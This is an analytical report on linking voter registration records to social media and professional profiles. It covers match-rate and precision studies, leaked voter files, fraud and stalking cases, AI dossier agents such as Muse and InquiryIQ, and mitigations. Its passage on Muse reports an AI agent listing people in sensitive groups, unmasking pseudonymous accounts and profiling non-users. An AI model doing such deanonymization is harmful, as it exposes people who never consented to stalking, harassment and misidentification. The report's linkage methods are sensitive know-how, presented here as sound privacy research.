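Searching for the name and the city together gave exactly one profile for 16 of the 100 voters and none for 82. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that only 36% of Facebook users showed their current city publicly.

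The researchers then turned the problem around. Instead of looking for each voter, they tried to find out which Facebook users lived in the city:

1. They collected 10,200 accounts that listed the city as home. Allowing for nicknames, 5,294 of these had a name that was also on the register.
2. They went through those people's friends, kept any friend whose name was on the register, and repeated the step with the people they had added. After examining over a million accounts, they had 35,556 candidates.
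3. They dropped 15,501 candidates who gave other places as both their hometown and their current city.

This left 20,055 accounts, which matched 16,457 voters, or about 31% of the register. Of these accounts, 7,197 listed the city as their hometown or current home. The others listed no location but had an average of about seven friends who said they lived there.

To be stricter, the researchers could require each account without a stated location to have a minimum number of friends among the candidates. For the 8,283 people who hid their friend lists, the researchers counted how many other candidates listed them as a friend. This misses some friendships, so they multiplied the count by 1.89 to make it comparable with counts from public lists. Someone who appeared on four lists would count as having 7.6 friends among the candidates. These friends might not be local, because nobody had verified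 where the candidates lived.

In 2019, Facebook shut down the search tool that had supplied the first 10,200 accounts, so nobody could repeat the study exactly. But the rest of the method relied on real names and public friend lists.

### How good the city's matches could be

Minkus and colleagues had no ground truth, so their "precision" counts one-to-one matches, whether or not they are correct. They also define "recall" unusually, as the share of the 16,457 matched voters who still have a match as the friendship requirement rises, so it starts at 100% by definition.

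The other reported figures allow a rough check. The 20,055 matches involve 16,457 voters, so if each voter has only one account, at most 82% of the matches can be right. The register had about 53,600 voters. If 58% of them used Facebook, the same share as American adults at the time, about 31,000 had an account to find. Even if the method had found the right account for all 16,457 matched voters, its recall in the usual sense would have been only about 53%.

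The researchers examined 50 voters who each matched two accounts. Some seemed to have abandoned an old account and opened a new one. In other cases, two residents seemed to share a name, but only one was registered to vote. If only the unregistered resident used Facebook, the method would produce a single, incorrect match.

The table shows how much the researchers knew about people with a single matching account before and after they joined the two sources.

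| Attribute | Public on Facebook | On the register | After joining and inferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street address | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Birth date | Under 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Party, or none | Under 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Sex | 17% | 33% | 94% |
| Relationship status | 21% | 0% | 57% |
| Education | 49% | 0% | 49% |
| Friends | 21% | 0% | 96% |

These percentages measure how often a field has a value, not how often the value is correct. The friends figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where 59% of all candidate accounts had a public friend list.

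The register supplied the address, birth date and party. The researchers inferred many of the other values, using first names to guess sex and shared addresses to guess who was married. They counted the only two voters at an address as married if they were a man and a woman over 21. Under this rule, the composite profile would wrongly list a widow and her grown son as a married couple. In larger households, both people had to be over 25 and less than ten years apart in age, but many brothers and sisters also meet those conditions. Nobody checked whether the 12,732 couples identified this way were married.

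A broker can also add a matched parent's address to profiles of the children, including those who have no account of their own.

### Panels of matched Twitter users

Social scientists usually want a large group of people whose age and party they know. They don't need to find everyone, so they can discard doubtful matches. Barberá did this in Ohio by removing duplicate names, and his study covered only Twitter users who had given their location.

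The largest academic effort is a panel of more than a million Twitter users that researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere have built up since 2017. Yang and colleagues, whose *DomainDemo* dataset draws on the panel, report that the team started with 290 million accounts that had posted between 2014 and early 2017 and compared the names on them with TargetSmart's national voter file. The team dropped any full name shared by ten or more accounts. For the remaining names, it accepted a match only if nobody else in the stated city or state had that name, either on Twitter or in the voter file. Shugars (2026), who has worked with the panel, summarizes this rule in a set of slides.

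If Nora had a Twitter account under her own name that gave Calder Mills as her location, the rule would link it to her register entry. If a second Nora Vesely registered there, the rule would link neither woman.

The panel has supported a series of studies:

- Nir Grinberg and colleagues used a pilot version to study fake news in the 2016 election. They found that a small share of voters accounted for most of the exposure and sharing, according to Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020), in *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*.
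- Shugars, Gitomer and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemics, Protests, and Publics*, expanded it to 1.6 million accounts. About 800,000 of these were active in the first nine months of 2020 and posted nearly 300 million tweets.
- DomainDemo uses over 1.5 million of the accounts to describe who shared links to 129,000 websites between 2011 and 2022.
- Smith, Gilsbach and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics*, used about 1.2 million panel members and the accounts they followed to identify 150 communities, including some built around local news.

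The last of these studies appeared nearly a decade after the team linked the accounts to voter records. A person who used a real name on Twitter in 2016 and switched to a pseudonym in 2018 could still be in the panel, because changing the name does not remove a stored match.

The researchers' agreement with TargetSmart forbids them to share anything that identifies a panel member. DomainDemo contains only totals for groups of people, and it leaves out websites that fewer than 50 panel members shared. It gives each group's state but not its county, because in a county with few residents, a combination of age, race and party could identify someone.

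### Why strict rules give few but reliable matches

Pathak, Madani and Joseph (2021) report in *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* that the panel's rule matches about 0.5% of the voter file. They estimate that the panel contains 1% to 3% of the Americans on Twitter who are eligible to vote. They also cite Grinberg and colleagues as finding that over 90% of members appeared to be linked to the right voter, a measure of accuracy that may depend partly on the judgment of whoever checked them.

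High precision and low recall are what a uniqueness rule should produce. Suppose an account shows a real name and a true location, and exactly one voter there has that name. The match is wrong if the account's owner never registered and the voter is somebody else with the same name. If a share *r* of adults are registered, and the area has on average *k* other adults with the name, the chance that the match is right is:

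1 / (1 + (1 − *r*) × *k*)

The table applies this with three-quarters of adults registered. It assumes that people with the same name are scattered at random and register independently.

| Other adults expected to share the name | Accounts that get a match | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 98% |
| 1 | 44% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% |

Matches on common names are unreliable, but the rule almost never produces them. If each row held a third of all accounts, 91% of the matches would be correct. Matching by state instead of city raises *k*, which makes matches fewer and less certain.

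Even in this example, the rule finds nearly half of the registered account holders. The actual panel includes far fewer, mainly because the rule works only for people who give their full name and location. The team's ethics approval covers a method that doesn't try to infer either, so an account such as saltmarsh_kite could never enter the panel.

### Who is missing from the panels

A uniqueness rule leaves out people who aren't registered to vote, have a common name, go by a nickname or have changed their surname since they registered. Smith and colleagues add that being able to share a true name and location online is a form of privilege, so the panel underrepresents many marginalized groups. In one version of the panel that Pathak and colleagues used, 85% of members with a recorded race were white, 8% were Black and 5% were Hispanic, though the vendor had estimated some members' race.

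*Using Administrative Records and Survey Data to Construct Samples of Tweeters* (Hughes, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) compared Twitter accounts matched to voter records with the accounts of users who told a survey they were registered to vote. The two groups behaved similarly, especially in how much they posted, but differed in demographics and party. Pathak and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that matched panels are demographically similar to American Twitter users. The paper's own summary is more cautious, and a matched panel may not represent everyone on a service.

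People left out of a panel may still be matched to their accounts. Researchers drop a voter with three possible accounts, but a stalker can look through all three for a familiar face. In Minkus and colleagues' test of names alone, 12 of the 100 voters had between two and five profiles under their name, few enough to check in an evening.

### Professional profiles

People are more likely to give their real name and city on a professional network, which makes matching much easier. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) studied whether companies with more Democratic staff take more liberal positions. They tried to match 12.2 million LinkedIn profiles of people who had worked at large American companies to a commercial voter file, and succeeded for 41.5%.

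Few people state their age on LinkedIn, so the researchers inferred it from the dates of each person's education or jobs. They then looked for a voter with the same name, a similar age and a home near the person's workplace. They began with homes within five miles and birth years within three years of the estimate. If that failed, they gradually widened the search to the whole state and to larger age gaps, always less than ten years. They also accepted nicknames and, eventually, names that matched only in the surname and the first four letters of the first name. They dropped anyone who matched several voters.

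Nora's professional profile lists her name, her city and the year of her degree, which is all this method needs. A match would add her exact birth date and, from the register itself, her street address. Someone who did this for every employee of a company would learn many of their home addresses, although most had shared only their careers.

Conway and colleagues also matched 39.9% of 11,643 executives and 38% of 17,550 board members, using business databases that gave their sex and year of birth but no work location. Better information about age didn't raise the match rate, perhaps because the researchers couldn't use location to distinguish people with the same name.

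The paper doesn't report how many of these matches were correct. It notes that an earlier study with the same method matched 40.4% of profiles, but similar match rates don't show that either study's matches were correct. Some errors are likely, because the later steps accept people with a loosely similar name and age anywhere in a state. These errors matter little for comparing the politics of whole companies, provided they are not concentrated in one party, but a wrong match would matter a great deal to an employee whose manager used it to look up her party.

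### What a match rate says about risk

A match rate can look high or low depending on whether it is a share of accounts or of voters. In *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yang, Imouza and colleagues (2026) matched Twitter users to the voter registers of five states and Washington, D.C., by name and county, and removed names that fitted more than one voter. They matched about 32,000 of the 129,000 accounts with a known location, or 25%. The registers listed about 50 million voters, so the same matches covered only about one voter in 1,500. The 25% figure is more relevant to a Twitter user who gives a real name and location.

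The researchers used these matches to check a model that guessed people's party from their profile descriptions. The model scored 97% on test accounts that experts had labeled, but its guesses agreed with the party registration of only 74% of matched users. A second model, which used people's posts, scored 93% on its own test and agreed with the registration of 73%. The researchers suggest that some registrations were out of date or no longer reflected people's views. Wrong matches would also lower the agreement, and the comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

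A high match rate can accompany very poor precision. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) studied links between voter records and phones. Two companies supplied the links in 2019 and 2020, using mobile advertising identifiers, codes that let advertisers recognize a device across apps. LiveRamp, a data company, found identifiers for 65% of the voters it was given. Kochava, which measures mobile advertising, found voters for 17% of the devices it was given.

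The researchers could check the links because PredictWise, a polling firm they had both worked with, had surveyed users of some of the same devices. They compared the age bracket and sex that each respondent reported with those of the linked voter. Age bracket and sex both matched for 21.8% of LiveRamp's links, and for 23.6% of the Kochava links that the company had labeled as identifying an individual and not just a household.

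Some wrong links agree by chance. With five age brackets and two sexes, a randomly chosen person would agree about 10% of the time. If correct links always agree, and wrong ones agree with probability *b*, the observed agreement *a* gives the precision:

precision = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For LiveRamp, this is (0.218 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 13%. For Kochava's individual links, it is about 15%. Respondents make mistakes and registers contain errors, so correct links won't always agree, but allowing for errors in 10% of correct links raises the estimates only to 15% for LiveRamp and 17% for Kochava.

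The LiveRamp estimate is based on 119 links, which were not a random sample, and both companies' products may have changed since. Within the sample, age and sex agreed for 41% of the links where the voter and the respondent were in the same state, but for only 7% of the others, which is no better than chance. By the same formula, about a third of the same-state links were correct. Requiring the states to match would therefore have removed more than half of the links but very few of the correct ones.

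Konitzer and Rothschild compare strict and loose methods by multiplying the match rate by the precision, which gives the share of people a method matches correctly. The Twitter panel correctly matches about 0.45% of voters (0.5% × 90%). LiveRamp's figures imply about 8.5% (65% × 13%), if each match is treated as a single link. The looser method would correctly match nearly 20 times as many voters, but it would also attach the wrong device to more than half of the voters submitted. An advertiser may accept those errors because a wasted ad costs little.

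A loose method is even more useful to someone willing to check its results. Kochava returned an average of nearly eight voters for each device it matched, and the formula suggests that only about 3% of these pairs were correct. But if each device has one owner, at most one of its voters can be right, so precision could not have exceeded 13%. A precision of 3% would mean that the list included the right person for about a quarter of the devices, and an investigator interested in one phone could check eight names by hand.

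### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of joining Facebook data to voter records involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American campaigns. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher working with the company, ran a Facebook app that paid people to take a personality survey. About a quarter of a million Americans used it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on a user's friends, so the app gathered information on tens of millions of people who had never installed it. Facebook ended this access in 2015.

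According to a 2019 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, an algorithm trained on the survey answers and Facebook data gave personality scores to the app's users and their friends. Cambridge Analytica matched the scores to voter records and used the results to profile voters and target advertising. In December 2019 the commission ruled that the company had deceived the app's users by telling them it would not collect their names or other identifying information. The company had gone bankrupt and didn't contest the case, so the commission's account was never tested at a hearing.

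The ICO, the British privacy regulator, separately investigated Cambridge Analytica and examined its computers. It reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. Cambridge Analytica's parent company had advertised thousands of data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. The ICO also found that some people inside the business doubted the accuracy of its work.

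Neither regulator measured whether the advertising changed anyone's vote. To do so, an ad written for anxious people would have to reach an anxious voter, which requires both the personality score and the match to a voter record to be right, and then persuade that voter. If, hypothetically, the score and the match were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right for 49% of voters.

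The loss of privacy matters even if the ads didn't persuade anyone. If Nora's friend Dana had installed the app, Cambridge Analytica could have attached a personality score to Nora's voter record even if Nora never used the app or saw an ad.

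## What a combined profile reveals and the harm it has done

A combined profile can reveal things that none of its sources contained. Nora Vesely's professional profile mentions that she drives to remote pumping stations. As saltmarsh_kite, she has posted on the forum about her epilepsy medication. Many places restrict driving after a seizure, so someone who reads both may wonder whether she is allowed to do her job. Neither account alone would have raised that suspicion, and it could easily be wrong, because many people with epilepsy drive legally.

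### What joining adds

If one record contains *m* facts about a person and another contains *n*, joining them creates *m* × *n* new pairs of facts. Ten facts on a professional profile and 40 on a forum make 400 pairs. Most would interest nobody, but Nora couldn't have checked them all before she posted.

The most dangerous pair is often an opinion and an address. Someone angry about Nora's complaint about the contamination report can't do much with the complaint or her voter register entry alone, but linking the two lets them go to her home.

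A profile can also expose relatives who have shared nothing online and so have nothing to delete. Suppose Nora's brother Tomas is registered to vote at her address, has no online accounts and works for a contractor that lays pipes for the utility. Anyone who links saltmarsh_kite to Nora's register entry learns that Tomas lives with a critic of the utility, and the contractor might stop giving him work.

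Later courts have reasoned much as the US Supreme Court did about rap sheets. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 ruling in which the European Union's highest court made Google drop an old newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. They also cite the "mosaic theory", under which US courts treat long-term tracking of someone's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though anyone could have seen each trip.

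### How one wrong match spreads

Suppose a second Nora Vesely, a retired teacher, also lives in Calder Mills. A broker building a profile of the engineer searches the register by name and city and picks the teacher's entry by mistake.

| Step | What the broker adds | Whom it really describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the professional profile to the register | Street address, birth date, party | The teacher |
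| 2. See who else is registered at the address | A husband | The teacher |
| 3. Match the name and birth date to court records | A bankruptcy | The teacher |
| 4. Match the line of work to a forum account | Epilepsy, the dispute with the manager | The engineer |
| 5. Estimate how risky she is as a customer | "High risk" | Nobody |

The match in step 3 would get a high score under Fellegi and Sunter's rule, because the name and birth date agree exactly. But the score only measures whether the bankruptcy belongs to the woman in the register entry, which it does. If the broker later finds the engineer's own records, the birth date in them won't match the profile, and the broker will probably reject them. So the profile looks more consistent as the broker adds to it, even though it started with a mistake.

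This can harm both women. A lender might turn down the engineer because of the teacher's bankruptcy, and someone angry about the forum posts might go to the teacher's house. Correcting the address later would not remove the bankruptcy unless the broker had recorded which match it came from. Companies that had already bought the profile would still have the old version.

This kind of failure doesn't show up in average accuracy. Suppose the first match is right for 90% of people, and each later addition is right 95% of the time if the first match was right and always wrong if it wasn't. Nine profiles in ten are then about 95% correct, and everything added to the tenth is wrong. Overall, about 86% of the additions are correct (0.9 × 0.95), which might lead a buyer to expect a few mistakes in every profile.

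### Dossiers on consenting volunteers

On December 1, 2026, Paleka and colleagues published the most direct test so far of what an outsider can assemble about one person. Their language model agent writes a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online, some for a fee. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the study, about 140 volunteers agreed to be investigated, and 89 read their whole dossier and answered questions about it. The agent started with each person's name and enough detail to tell them apart from others with the same name.

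The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. The volunteers gave these ratings:

- **Accuracy:** They scored the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 on average.
- **Surprise:** The median volunteer found 11 items surprising. About 80% found at least one item that, in Antipov's account, they considered extremely hard to find. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, describes the same 80% as people shocked by at least one finding.
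- **Effort:** They estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.
- **Harm:** 27% thought that the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

One dossier gave the dates of a volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner. The dates overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed that this "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". Neither set of dates would have revealed it alone. Another volunteer's dossier had a home address that the volunteer believed was not online anywhere. The agent also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for years, although one case is not enough to tell how often it would find an account like saltmarsh_kite.

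Some of the most sensitive findings were about people other than the volunteers. One volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. Another volunteer's dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. Unlike the volunteers, their relatives and former partners had not agreed to the investigation.

The researchers also hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering their families, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI.

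| | Investigators | Agent, small budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per investigation | $284 | $16 | $70 |
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | About 55% | 78% |

The first two costs give the study's headline figure, that the agent matched professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. Like recall, the percentages don't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, and that difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

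The investigators had only about four hours and could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources available only offline. They investigated only seven people, and the 88 questions are not independent tests, because someone with an unusual name or a talkative family would be easier to investigate on every question. The factor of 18 is therefore a rough estimate for online research and could be quite different for another seven people.

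The questionnaire has limits too. Roughly a third of the volunteers didn't finish it, and their dossiers may have been duller or more upsetting than the rest. People who agree to an investigation may also have less to hide than people who refuse. Even without these biases, sampling error means that the 27% who feared serious harm could represent anywhere from about 18% to 36% of similar people.

### Errors in a convincing document

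Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or ruled out. Both findings can hold because even a low error rate produces mistakes in a long dossier. If each of 115 statements had an independent 3% chance of being false, at least one would be false 97% of the time.

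This is far better than the result Radway and colleagues got for inferences from smartphone data, where people rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate. The difference is probably because much of a dossier repeats published facts, while the smartphone study tested only guesses.

Some of the mistakes were harmless, such as when the agent identified a family's Facebook page for its cat as the profile of a volunteer's sister. But in another dossier, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, an accusation the volunteer thought could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. A dossier of 300 statements would contain about nine false ones, one of which could cause such harm.

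The volunteers could spot these mistakes because they knew their own lives. An employer or a police officer reading about a stranger can't, and may not even try. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident.

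Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made people more careful, but they still declined to answer much less often than people without AI. The experiments used general questions, so they don't measure how people read dossiers, but they suggest that a warning about possible errors may not be enough, particularly when the reader loses nothing by being wrong about someone else.

### What $100 buys

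At the investigators' hourly rate, 30 hours of work would cost $2,160. For that price, Nora's manager could order a dossier on each of 21 engineers and look for one who flies kites. This is easier than starting from a pseudonymous account and searching everyone who might own it, which is what Lermen and colleagues did.

A price of $100 per dossier still protects some people. The fraudster in the earlier example expected to make $10 from each attempt and would lose money on dossiers even at $16 each. Profiling all five million voters in a state at $100 each would cost $500 million. For now, full dossiers are affordable for someone with a short list of targets or a government interested in a few thousand people. The researchers expect this to extend to many more people as costs fall.

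### Profiles already sold and leaked

Companies were selling combined profiles long before agents could write them. In 2014, Cambridge Analytica added personality scores to voter records. These profiles are less detailed than a dossier, but they cover most of the adult population and sometimes leak all at once.

In 2016 the security researcher Chris Vickery found a database of 154 million American voters that anyone could open online. The Daily Dot's *154 million voter records exposed, revealing gun ownership, Facebook profiles, and more* (2016) lists the fields included for everyone, among them name, address, age, phone number, party, ethnicity, estimated income and how often the person voted. Some entries also recorded whether someone owned a gun or was likely to have children, and some had an email address or a link to a Facebook profile. Where an entry had a Facebook link, a stranger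 would not have needed to match the voter record to a profile.

The data seemed to come from L2, a company that sells voter files. L2 traced the database to a client, which took it offline within three hours of Vickery's call. The client said hackers had taken down its firewall. L2 described the file as an old copy with only a few of its usual fields, which suggests that the full product contained much more.

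Vickery had found two other such databases shortly before, one with 191 million voter records and the other with over 56 million. In the second, 19 million profiles included details such as gun ownership, Bible study and "Christian values". Nobody ever confirmed who had exposed the two databases.

The Daily Dot doesn't connect any of these leaks to an attack or fraud, though data similar to the largest file later went on sale on the dark web. Such harm is hard to trace, because a victim rarely learns where a criminal got an address. An assessor should assume that anyone registered to vote in the United States in 2016 may have an old profile in circulation. Many of those people will have moved, but their birth dates and relatives are the same.

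### Tools from Clearview and Meta

In autumn 2026 two large companies had agents that could build profiles, one still in testing and one already available to the public. The facial recognition company Clearview AI lets police search a huge collection of online photographs for a face. Lacsina, summarizing a *WIRED* report in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, writes that Clearview's prototype, InquiryIQ, takes a possible match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, associates and social media accounts. In September Clearview said it had not released the tool to police and that a human would have to verify the results.

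InquiryIQ's starting point makes it vulnerable to the error in the invented example. If the face match is wrong, the agent may still find plenty of accurate information, but all of it will be about the wrong person. Checking that an address belongs to the named person would not reveal the problem, so the officer has to go back and check the face match.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, was released on September 8, 2026. It can search Facebook and Instagram posts to an extent that other companies' assistants can't. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026) describes a two-day test in which journalists asked Muse to find people in sensitive groups, including poll workers, Iranian dissidents, transgender teachers, undocumented immigrants and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them.

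Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request, and sometimes added a full name or an employer. It named one person whose identity news organizations had withheld for fear of persecution, and linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner. It refused some requests, but not consistently. Meta's terms forbid using its AI to invade people's privacy or carry out surveillance.

The test showed that a standalone request to a consumer product could produce such lists, but the journalists' examples aren't enough to measure how accurate the lists were. A list of supposed poll workers might include people who had only argued about an election, and a harasser might target them anyway.

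Muse's main safeguards protect its users' data, but the people on the journalists' lists had never dealt with Muse and had no say in the search. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse Is Building Dossiers on Your Friends and Family* (2026) reports, citing internal files, that the agent also builds detailed profiles of its users' contacts, including people who never signed up. If that is right, Muse could build a profile of someone like Tomas because his sister connected her email.

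### Attacks and threats

In June 2025 a gunman in Minnesota killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband. He also wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife. According to an FBI affidavit, the suspect's notebooks listed dozens of officials, along with services that sell personal information such as home addresses.

The notebooks are strong evidence that the suspect was interested in such services, but they don't prove that one of those services supplied the addresses. Some legislators' home addresses were also available on official or campaign websites. Brokers often take addresses from voter registers, so a register could have been the original source, but this is speculation.

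An older case has a clearer link to a seller of personal data. In 1999 a stalker in New Hampshire bought Amy Boyer's workplace address from an online investigation firm, then killed her as she left work. The state's supreme court ruled in 2003 that firms selling such information must take reasonable care not to endanger the people it concerns, because stalking is a foreseeable risk. The firm had obtained the address through a deceptive phone call, so the case is not evidence of harm from voter records.

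Voter data mattered in a campaign of threats before the 2020 presidential election. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two Iranian men with taking part in it. According to the indictment, the conspirators took data on more than 100,000 voters from a state election website. Tens of thousands of voters received emails, supposedly from the far-right Proud Boys, threatening to injure them unless they changed their party and voted for Donald Trump. Such a threat is convincing only if the sender knows the recipient's party, which many states disclose to anyone who asks.

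These cases required different amounts of linking, but none required anyone to identify a pseudonymous account. Legislators are public figures, and the stalker already knew Boyer's name. There is now much stronger evidence that strangers can find someone like Nora, but still no evidence that people have been attacked after an agent linked their accounts.

### Fraud

Criminals have bought broker data to choose victims. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US criminal case. It admitted that employees had sold lists of consumers to people running mail frauds, many of which targeted the elderly. The lists covered more than 30 million people, and Epsilon had used statistical models to select those most likely to respond. The fraudsters therefore relied on an inferred attribute, the likelihood of responding, and didn't need to know anything about their victims'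 social media accounts. Prosecutors didn't attribute the fraud to voter records.

Evidence that agents make fraud more effective is weaker. In *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, Huq and Sancho show how quickly AI can turn professional profiles into material for a personalized attack. They work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, and they measure preparation, not money stolen. A criminal who prepares faster can approach more people, but the number of victims also depends on how many people believe the message.

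### People mistaken for somebody else

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry video image of the thief to an old photograph from Williams's driver's license. The police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had only watched the same video and had not witnessed the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

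The second identification looked like confirmation but added almost no independent evidence. A composite profile can gain the same false support if an investigator checks an address from one broker against another broker who bought the same data. Human verification of the kind Clearview promises will catch wrong matches only if the person checking has a separate source.

Williams's arrest involved a face and a license photograph, not voter records. The citizenship checks described earlier did use voter records directly, and they flagged some voters in Travis County who had already proved that they were citizens. The state's own records were enough to expose these errors, but someone had to check them.

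### State surveillance

Governments can act on a profile with powers that a broker lacks, such as arrest and deportation. BuzzFeed News found that employees of 1,803 publicly funded agencies had used or tested Clearview's facial recognition before February 2020. The agencies included police forces, immigration authorities and public schools. In many cases, the agency's leaders didn't know, so they may unintentionally give a wrong answer if an assessor asks whether the agency uses such a tool.

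Meineck (2025), in *Bundesregierung macht Datenkauf zum Staatsgeheimnis*, reports that the German government will not disclose whether its security agencies buy from data brokers, although such purchases would have no secure legal basis. The refusal is not evidence that the agencies buy the data, but without an answer no one can rule out that they do.

Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that public authorities, including police, welfare offices and migration authorities, use to predict who will break a law or rule. These systems can work entirely from an agency's own files, so the harm they cause is not evidence that linking accounts causes harm. The closest case involving voter records is the US government's collection of state voter lists. There are fears that the lists will be used for immigration enforcement, but no such harm has been documented so far.

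### Self-censorship

People may change their behavior because they think somebody is watching, even if nobody is. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the lost readers had probably done nothing wrong. The study is about surveillance by a government with access to internet traffic, so it can't show how forum members would react to the possibility of a stranger using an agent to link their accounts.

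The evidence for voter registers is more direct. In 2017 a federal commission on election integrity asked the states for their voter files, and more than 3,000 people in Colorado canceled their registrations over the next few weeks. That was only about one in a thousand of the state's voters, and some would have canceled anyway because they were moving. But many told election officials that they didn't want the commission to have their information, and those who never registered again gave up their vote.

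## Measures that reduce the risk

Canceling a voter registration keeps a person's address out of later copies of the register, but it also leaves them unable to vote. Most other measures have smaller drawbacks. Each one interferes with a particular step of linkage, so its value depends on who is attempting the linkage and what they already know.

### Election offices

Releasing birth years instead of full birth dates does little to stop someone who has estimated Nora's age from her posts, because they have only an approximate birth year and can still compare it with the register. It does make it harder to link her register entry to court records and broker files that list full birth dates. The day and month provide log₂ 365, or 8.5, bits of information, and Golle found that hardly anyone is unique within a ZIP code without them.

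Publishing only birth years, instead of full birth dates, makes voter rolls harder for outsiders to audit. Suppose a register contains 100,000 pairs of different people with the same name, and birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. An auditor looking for duplicates would wrongly flag about five pairs using full dates, but about 1,700 using only years. The election office could compare the full dates itself and publish the result, but then outsiders would have to trust the office they are trying to check.

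Withholding a field from the voter file may hold up better in court than restricting how people use the file. Maine had restricted the use and publication of its file. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped the state from enforcing those limits against a group that compares states' voter rolls, because the limits conflicted with the federal law that opens registration records to the public. The court noted that states could still redact highly sensitive details.

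Most states run address confidentiality programs, mainly for victims of domestic abuse, stalking and similar crimes. The state gives participants a substitute address, forwards their mail and keeps their real address, the most dangerous field in the voter register, off public records. Someone who correctly matches an account to a participant's register entry then finds a government mailbox address instead of a home address. In the 2004 survey that Minkus and colleagues reproduce, 27 states let certain voters, such as abuse victims or public figures, withhold some or all of their registration.

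Nora probably wouldn't qualify unless somebody had already threatened her. Even if she did, her brother Tomas is registered at the same address, so anyone who knew they were related could look him up instead. The programs' effect on violence is hard to measure, because there is rarely any record of a stalker failing to find an address.

None of these measures recalls copies that an office has already released. They mainly protect people who register or move afterward.

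### Platforms

Minkus and colleagues recommended that Facebook users who hide their friend list also disappear from their friends' public lists. On Nora's forum, this would hide all six of her friendships instead of one. In the city study, it would have removed the friendship evidence for the 8,283 people with hidden lists, because the researchers had reconstructed it from other people's lists. The Chinese service WeChat had already gone further by not showing anyone's friend list, even to friends.

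Hiding friend lists makes it harder for people to find old acquaintances. It also leaves other evidence in place, including public groups, which revealed more than friendships in most of Zheleva and Getoor's tests.

Researchers urged Facebook to drop its real-name rule, as Google+ had done. Names connect most accounts to voter registers, so a pseudonym can prevent that match completely. Facebook defended the rule as a way for people to know whom they are dealing with. Dropping it does make impersonation easier, and helps only people who stop using their real names.

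Rate limits and scraping detection make bulk collection harder. The city study examined more than a million Facebook accounts. If a platform hypothetically limited each account to viewing 1,000 profiles a day, one account would need nearly three years to collect a million, but 100 accounts could do it in ten days. The platform therefore also has to detect accounts that work together. No rate limit would stop Nora's manager, who only needs to read one person's posts.

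Limits on bulk access can't protect posts that somebody has already copied. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used Reddit comments that were already in several large public archives. The limits also obstruct researchers, who need bulk access to study a platform.

Turning off lookup by email address or phone number blocks a more direct way to link accounts. If the same email address leads to accounts on two services, one person almost certainly owns both. But turning off lookup also prevents users from finding people they know by uploading their contacts.

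### Data publishers

A publisher can make a table *k*-anonymous by removing fields or making them less precise, but this doesn't always hide sensitive facts. If Nora is one of five women whose records share the same identifying details, and all five have epilepsy, an outsider can learn that she has it without knowing which record is hers.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a publisher releases. A randomized method *M* satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results *S*:

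P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

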